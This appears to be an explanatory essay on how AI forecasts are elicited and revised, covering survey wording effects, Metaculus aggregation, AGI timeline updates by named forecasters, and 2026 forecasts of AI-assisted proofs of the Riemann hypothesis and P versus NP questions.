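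These respondents were college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They were not AI researchers or trained forecasters. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the familiar claim that the median AI expert sees a 2% risk might become 1 in 50,000 if experts were asked for odds. The comparison did not test this, because it included no experts. Grace and colleagues expect quantitative training to reduce the effect. They also point out that researchers who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little, so more reflection does not seem to lead to very low estimates.

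The experiment also changed both the answer format and the examples. The lightning and presidency examples may have lowered the answers whatever the format, or people may associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections. To separate these explanations, a new experiment would have to give the same rare examples as percentages, and ask for odds alongside only common examples.

Smaller changes in wording can produce conflicting answers. In 2023, one group of AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Another group gave 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. The 5% median may therefore have held steady partly because 5% is a natural small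 number to write down. This slightly weakens the case that publicity about AI risk left researchers' estimates unchanged, because a change from 0.1% to 1% might not have shown up in their answers.

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. The 2023 survey also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and half of those asked saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers to the two versions among 1,329 respondents.

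### Forecasting a vote

A dispute in 2025 showed that researchers can also misdescribe the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, for example, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and outcompete any software engineer. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

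Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the panel was asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Their answers were therefore forecasts of each scenario's vote share, not its probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning, and the expected vote share alone is not enough to work out that chance.

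A made-up example shows how little can be inferred from the answer about a person's own view. One expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it if it did not. On average, she expects a vote share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A second expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance. He also thinks 80% would choose "rapid" if it happened, but he thinks 20% would choose it if it did not. His figure is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. The two answers are almost identical, although the first expert thinks rapid progress is four times as likely. Some panelists probably also missed the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress.

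Bouchard had two other complaints. The announcement left out the words "best matching", so it implied that experts expected a whole scenario to come true. And the slow scenario already assumed so much progress that it might have pulled answers upwards, because nobody could choose stagnation. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, accepted the first complaint within days. He replied to the second that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

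Murphy also defended asking panelists to predict how the panel would vote. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute could never score a plain probability, but it can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but a predicted vote share is still not the probability that a scenario will happen. In early December 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

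A later survey worded its question more clearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a real probability, though still of what the panel will say. But the paper describes the bar inconsistently. The main text sets it at the 90th percentile of professionals in each non-physical occupation, while a footnote sets it at "the top human performance".

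### Comparing one survey with another

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 so that it can measure changes over time, and it repeats every version of a question that has turned out to be sensitive to wording. In 2023 the forecast wait was 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL, so the wording changed the level almost fourfold, but both waits had fallen by about 35% since 2022. Someone who saw only one of the two questions would have measured about the same proportional change, but would not have known which level to trust.

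Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast wait for HLMI shortened by seven or eight years, while the wait for FAOL lengthened from 120 years to 142. Chance may explain some of this difference, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016. However, the forecast dates for most individual tasks also moved later, so the HLMI question may have been the exception. Keeping a question's wording constant rules out a wording change as the cause of a trend, but another equally reasonable question might still show a different trend.

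Comparisons between different surveys lack even that protection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares forecasts from prediction markets and computing-based models, which fall in the 2030s, with the researchers' forecast of 2047. But it defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to do most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than the ability to do every task. The gap is also no larger than the 17-year difference between the forecasts of AI researchers asked to name a year and those asked to name a probability.

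## AGI forecasts from the same people over time

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each of its surveys, so its results can't show how far any one researcher's forecasts moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. The institute announced it as a three-year project in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

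### One question asked twice

In its first survey of the panel, in summer 2025, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

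| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

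Individuals moved much more than the averages did. About a quarter of them shifted by more than the distance between credit cards and electricity, but the shifts went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Everyone had seen the same nine months of AI news, so no single event can have moved the whole panel in the same direction. Some of the movement is probably noise, because a person without a firm view may divide the probabilities differently on another day. Asking the same question again after a week or two would show how much of the movement is noise.

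The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. The level they most often rated likeliest was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

These results don't show whether the panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved, because the institute first asked for one in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The next two surveys covered other subjects. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered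 benefits such as longer lives and economic growth. So the panel has one repeated measurement so far, and it predates the events that led several well-known forecasters to change their dates in November 2026.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has a longer record. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since August 2020, and about 1,900 people have answered it. They can revise their answers whenever they like.

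A single AI system must meet four conditions to count as general. Manifold copies these conditions for its own version of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose it as an AI. It must also answer exam questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. An AI could do all of this and still be unable to do most jobs, while one that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't build the car.

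Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A forecast stays in the calculation until the forecaster replaces or withdraws it, so the published date includes the views of people who haven't looked at the question for years. The median therefore lags behind what the same people would say if asked today.

Metaculus's weighting of forecasts limits the lag. It orders forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,500 forecasts, the newest 52 or so carry half the total weight, and the older half carry almost none. The published date can therefore respond quickly if a few dozen people forecast after an event, but it hardly moves if only a few do.

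Metaculus's weighting makes it hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind. An old copy of the Metaculus page shows a date of November 2031 from 1,421 forecasters, and a later copy shows April 2030 from 1,499. The 78 newcomers could have caused the whole shift even if nobody else changed their forecast. Withdrawals can also move the published figure. In an example from the site's guide, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although the other two forecasts are unchanged.

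### The Metaculus date since 2020

| When | Median date | Wait | What was happening in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 years | OpenAI had just released GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 years | OpenAI had not announced a successor |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years | Google had published PaLM in April; ChatGPT was a month away |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years | OpenAI had released GPT-4 and announced its o3 reasoning model |
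| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.7 years | Progress was slower than some prominent forecasts |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years | AI coding agents had become widely used |
| Mid-November 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 years | METR had reported faster progress inside Anthropic |

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the 2022 figure, and the March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the page saved by the reference site Longterm Wiki. The forecast date moved six years earlier in spring 2022 alone. The events in the last column happened at about the same time as the changes, but the median doesn't show why people changed their forecasts.

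The largest change in the table came between August 2020 and October 2021, when the median date moved fifteen years later without any striking event. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI would have moved their date only about fourteen months later over that period. The August 2020 date may have been an overreaction to GPT-3 that faded as the novelty wore off. It could also reflect the views of only a handful of people, because the question had just opened.

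The shift during 2025 is easier to judge. The forecast date moved 38 months later between the early 2025 copy and the October one. The eight or nine months that passed without general AI would explain only that much of the shift, so forecasters must also have become less confident that it was close. Even so, the move was modest compared with their uncertainty. In early 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and the new date, June 2033, is well inside that range. A later copy shows that by October the middle half ran from 2028 to 2045.

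The date then returned to April 2030, the same month it had shown in early 2025. By then, however, the forecast wait had fallen from five years to less than three and a half.

A forecast that moves a lot may deserve less trust for that reason alone. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the site's forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more in total. The movement may not have caused the errors, since forecasts on hard questions tend both to move more and to be wrong more often.

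### Before and after ChatGPT

The 169 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, made their last changes on 31 October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The institute ran a follow-up survey from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out during that period.

In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game. Experts gave 2046. On the same day, the Metaculus forecast was 2040 for a harder test, which requires the model car. Because the Metaculus test is harder, its forecasters and the superforecasters were at least twenty years apart. The earliest and latest dates in the table above are only seventeen years apart,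 so these forecasts differed more between groups than over time.

The tournament's forecasters gave lower probabilities of AGI in the follow-up, after ChatGPT's release, even though it asked about a later date. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 46%. In the follow-up, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave 25%. The drop doesn't show that ChatGPT made them more sceptical, because the follow-up used a much more demanding definition. It required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation.

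Many of the answers also conflicted. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Differences this large between two versions of one question could easily hide any effect of ChatGPT.

The wording did stay the same for one question, which was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Some economists expect that kind of growth from very capable AI. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up. The experts' median fell from 19% to 10%, but mostly different experts answered, and only ten of those who took the follow-up had forecast this question in the tournament. Some people may also have answered the follow-up before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters'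 answers are still some evidence that ChatGPT's first weeks did little to change long-range views, which is consistent with Metaculus forecasters hardly changing their forecasts in response to it.

### Named forecasters from 2023 to 2026

Some forecasters publish their dates under their own names, so readers can see who changed their mind. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected forecasts from thirteen such people, including the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as from Metaculus and FutureSearch. It included only forecasters who had published at least two dates with a range of uncertainty for something close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

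Most of the forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, though this leaves out anyone who kept the same date. The pattern is approximate because FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time and accepted slightly different definitions of AGI.

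The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and advances extremely fast during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Newspapers later compared that most likely year with his newer medians, and Longterm Wiki explains that this made his change of mind look larger than it was.

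By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April he moved the date to mid-2028, while Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the most important reason was new data from METR, an independent organisation that measures AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

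In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they had become somewhat more confident because three methods of forecasting the automated coder had given similar dates. Less than three months later they made a much larger revision. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, would arrive before 2029. In November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

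Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic from 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

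It is reasonable to doubt a model when something happens that it rated very unlikely. How far a forecast should move also depends on how reliable the observation is, and this one is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, and 1.1 would be barely any change. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power can't explain the change. Lifland and colleagues checked their new date against several simple extrapolations, most of which gave 2027 or mid-2028. But several of these extrapolations rely on figures from Anthropic or its staff, so any error in that company's data would affect them all.

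### Drift, evidence or imitation

Most of these people moved their forecasts earlier, then later, then earlier again, each time more or less together. At the end of the FutureSearch compilation, its author admits having a good idea which way their next revision will go, which is a sign that they should have revised their forecast already.

The automatic drift of median dates explains part of the movement in the middle period, but not the moves in the other direction. Two reversals in a row could be a sign of overreaction, but they would also happen a quarter of the time if a coin toss decided each period's direction. The thirteen people were also following the same news, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

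The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they were responding more to evidence than to salient events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the AI Futures Project had predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This made it sensible for the forecasters to move their AGI dates later, as they did in 2025, and it was also sensible to move them earlier when METR measured faster progress in 2026. But the forecasters were also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That may be a fair judgment of what the model can do, but a salient event would affect forecasters in the same way.

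Forecasters also imitated one another to some extent, though much of this was open and deliberate. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to repeated predictions of early automation from AI company researchers they respected. In August, data from Anthropic suggested that AI's help to programmers was growing fast enough to double in about three and a half months. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt. All three forecasters are in FutureSearch's chart. Metaculus now lists the project's November post among the key factors for its AGI question. Even in the 2022 tournament, some teams argued for earlier dates on the grounds that other forecasts had recently moved earlier.

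Deferring to well-informed people is reasonable, and in August it made Kokotajlo more cautious, but it can lead forecasters to count the same evidence twice. If ten forecasters move because of one METR report, and an eleventh moves because those ten changed their minds, the eleventh has evidence from only one report. Evidence probably determined which way these forecasters moved, while imitation made them look more unanimous than their separate reasons justified.

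The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees the November revisions mainly as the end of an underreaction. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their rapid internal progress. He also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These complaints are compatible, because someone who ignored evidence for months can still overreact once they notice it. By 19 November the revisions were in the news. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year or so.

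### Near-term forecasts against results

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but similar forecasters have also made predictions due within a year or two. In a survey that opened around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared their median forecasts with the results.

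| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
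| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores changed during the survey, when OpenAI announced o3. The forecasters did well on most of the tests, and their worst miss was on cybersecurity, where their forecast was too low. They also expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but that can't fully explain the miss, because tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, would still have given only $19 billion. They expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was. People who think about AI every day may have overestimated how much everyone else does.

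LEAP's experts were much too cautious about a test of hard programming problems. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the experts made their forecasts, the top four models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones. Going from three to five is a smaller jump than going from one to five, but GPT-5.2 still reached the 2030 forecast almost five years early.

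METR's time horizon almost reached the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. By the end of 2026, AI was often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. An 80% success rate is a stricter standard than often finishing such tasks, but the experts' 2030 forecast now looks too late.

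These results make it less likely that the panel overreacted when it raised its estimate of AI's impact by a fraction of a level. The panel's members had expected slower progress than they got, as the AI researchers had in 2022.

Short-term accuracy is less helpful for choosing between AGI dates, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much can be inferred from those scores about the distance to HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the tests about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their accuracy therefore doesn't favor the survey's median date of 2030, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, accurate test forecasts put HLMI on track for that year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion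 Tournament* also found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, even though their dates for advanced AI had been fourteen years apart.

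## Forecasts of mathematical proofs in 2026

Some forecasts of mathematical proofs can already be checked, unlike forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A week before the announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2035.

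The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Riemann thought all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, the critical line. If they do, the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by little more than √n.

### The Riemann date before the proof

In July 2025, the Metaculus question on the hypothesis had 65 forecasters and a median date of April 2044, according to a list beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). The middle half of the forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075, so forecasters gave about a 25% chance of a resolution within five years. If that chance is spread evenly over the five years, they gave about a 7% chance of a resolution by 20 November 2026, so the proof alone is weak evidence that the 2025 forecast was bad.

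The 2026 forecasts are harder to excuse because forecasters had much more evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the median forecast was still in the 2040s in July. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) help date what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
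|---|---|
| 10 September | The Clay Mathematics Institute responds to claims of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI announces 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem |
| Around mid-October | The mathematician Terence Tao suggests 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Mid-November | The Metaculus median is 2035 |
| 16 November | Alpöge and Claude finish their proof |
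| 20 November | Alpöge announces it |

One of OpenAI's manuscripts dealt with a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the critical line, but they could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that limit. AI lowered the limit to 3/8. This cuts the possible error in the estimate of the number of primes up to n from nearly n to about n^(7/8). The full hypothesis would cut it to about n^(1/2). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the weaker result already provided most of what a full proof would imply for number theory. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement whether a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

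Metaculus forecasters seem to have updated less on the autumn's results. If they gave the hypothesis the same chance of being resolved in each year it remained open, and July's median was 2044, then the chance of a resolution within ten years rose from about 32% to 56% by mid-November. That implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, which looks low because AI had just settled hundreds of known problems and made partial progress on this one. AI progress would have had to stall for the hypothesis to remain unresolved for another ten years.

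Forecasters had some reasons for caution. After the advance of 1896, 130 years passed without a proof, so partial progress had been a poor guide to when the hypothesis would be proved. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that Anthropic had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and that Claude had quickly given up and turned to a related question. Forecasters also lacked the best evidence, which was private. Alpöge's own timeline starts with another OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November, so he was finishing the proof while outsiders were still forecasting 2035.

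Claude did worse than the Metaculus forecasters. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A median of 2035 implies about 0.9% for the same window. Claude later decided that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

The 2035 date also depended on very few people. Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily, so if the question still had about 65 forecasters, the newest nine or ten carried half the weight. In November 2025 another Metaculus question, with 21 forecasters, had a forecast of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, according to a list beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). That is more than fifteen years later than the main question's date in July 2025, and the gap is larger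 than the main question's shift from 2044 to 2035. Some of the older forecasts were also out of date. Mowshowitz assumes that people who were paying attention expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026.

Play-money traders thought an early proof was more likely. In a tiny market called *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the price of "no proof" fell from 86% in October 2025 to 75% by February 2026. In June 2026, traders in a larger market gave AI a 41.9% chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035, according to the aggregator Coinrithm.

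Forecasters were probably slow to update. The main evidence is that they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and in 2022 AI researchers made the same mistake about many tasks.

### AI and the Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP. Clay had recognised a solution to only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. The medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60%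 by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts differed widely among themselves. A quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

None of these forecasts has resolved, despite the Riemann proof. A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have needed to be published by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed this and gave a 2% chance, as he explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave 10%, which suggests that many others forecast whether a problem would be solved and overlooked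 the rules.

The 2030 question could resolve either way for the same reason. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029. But the Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and on 4 December 2026 it defended the "unhurried nature" of its process. The panel's doubts about recognition by 2030 may therefore prove correct, even though AI did the mathematics in 2026.

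The experts' reasons are easier to judge. Many low forecasters thought that language models lacked the necessary creativity, and some thought entirely new architectures were needed. Later events have weakened that argument. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but that record turned out to be of little use in predicting what AI would do. High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. Low forecasters mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. Mayland gave it more weight than anything else and forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. By September 2026, about two months after the end of Hassabis's timeframe, the Clay Mathematics Institute was responding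 to claims of a Navier–Stokes solution.

Forecasts on Metaculus had drifted the other way during 2025. One question asked when AI, working independently, would settle a Millennium problem and have the result published. Between January and late November, the median date moved from December 2033 to June 2035, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), in a year when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The number of forecasters rose from 14 to 20 over the same period, so the newcomers may have caused the whole shift.

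Answer format also mattered here. In July 2025, traders in a play-money market called *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 2025–2029 a 31% chance when the later options were also five-year periods. Traders in a near-copy, where the later options covered 20 years or more, gave the same five years a 55% chance. Different people traded in the two markets, but a 24-point gap is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone.

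### The jump in the P versus NP market

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most complexity theorists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP). On Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, people can bet on when someone will resolve the question. Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) explains that the price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens corresponds to a predicted probability of that event. By 25 November, the market's implied probability of a resolution before 2028 had risen from about 5% to above 50% in a week.

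A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so the jump needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19. The two major pieces of evidence that week were the Riemann proof and the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It means that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, can't be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Proving this does not settle P versus NP, but it is much closer to that problem than the Riemann hypothesis is.

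The two proofs are not independent evidence, because once the Riemann proof had shown how good AI had become at mathematics, another famous proof three days later was less of a surprise. If they were independent, each would need a ratio of about 4.4, since 4.4 × 4.4 is roughly 19.

The two proofs together could supply a likelihood ratio of 19 only if they seemed unlikely enough beforehand. Suppose traders had given them a 1% chance of both arriving by that week. To move from 5% to 50%, traders would have to put that chance at 10% if someone is going to resolve P versus NP before 2028, and at about 0.5% if not. Those figures are believable, because if an AI can resolve P versus NP in 2027, related systems would probably be proving famous theorems in 2026. But the first figure always has to be ten times the overall chance, and it can't exceed 100%, so anyone who had given the two proofs more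 than a 10% chance could not rationally go from 5% to 50% because of them.

Traders can therefore defend the jump only if they had good reason to be very surprised. If October's results should have made a Riemann proof look fairly likely, they should also have raised the P versus NP price, but it was still about 5% six weeks later. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction for much the same reason, saying the price should have been above 5% to begin with. If it had started at 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4 would have been enough to bring it to 50%.

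However, he has no strong opinion on whether the new 2028 price is wrong, and he thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. If 50% is about right, there is no reason to expect the price to fall back, and the jump belatedly corrected an underreaction.

The fame of the Riemann hypothesis may have affected the timing, since 722 less famous results had left the price so low. There is also a good reason to give the hypothesis extra weight, which is that people had named it in advance as the test of dangerously capable AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out after the proof. Earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Häggström reports that some people now say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. If they are right, its proof is weaker evidence about P versus NP.

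### Whether P versus NP is next

Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, both complexity theorists, believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how close a proof is. In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year "for now", but he still sees no good approach to P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stands by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

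Their disagreement depends partly on whether AI needs an existing approach to build on. It had one for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for a related problem that mathematicians had already solved, and he guided Claude to the right setting before it overtook him. The proof of VP ≠ VNP might provide such an approach for P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown that its methods carry over. Aaronson's "not far" gives no date, so it can't be scored against the market. Fortnow's prediction conflicts with a 50% chance before 2028.

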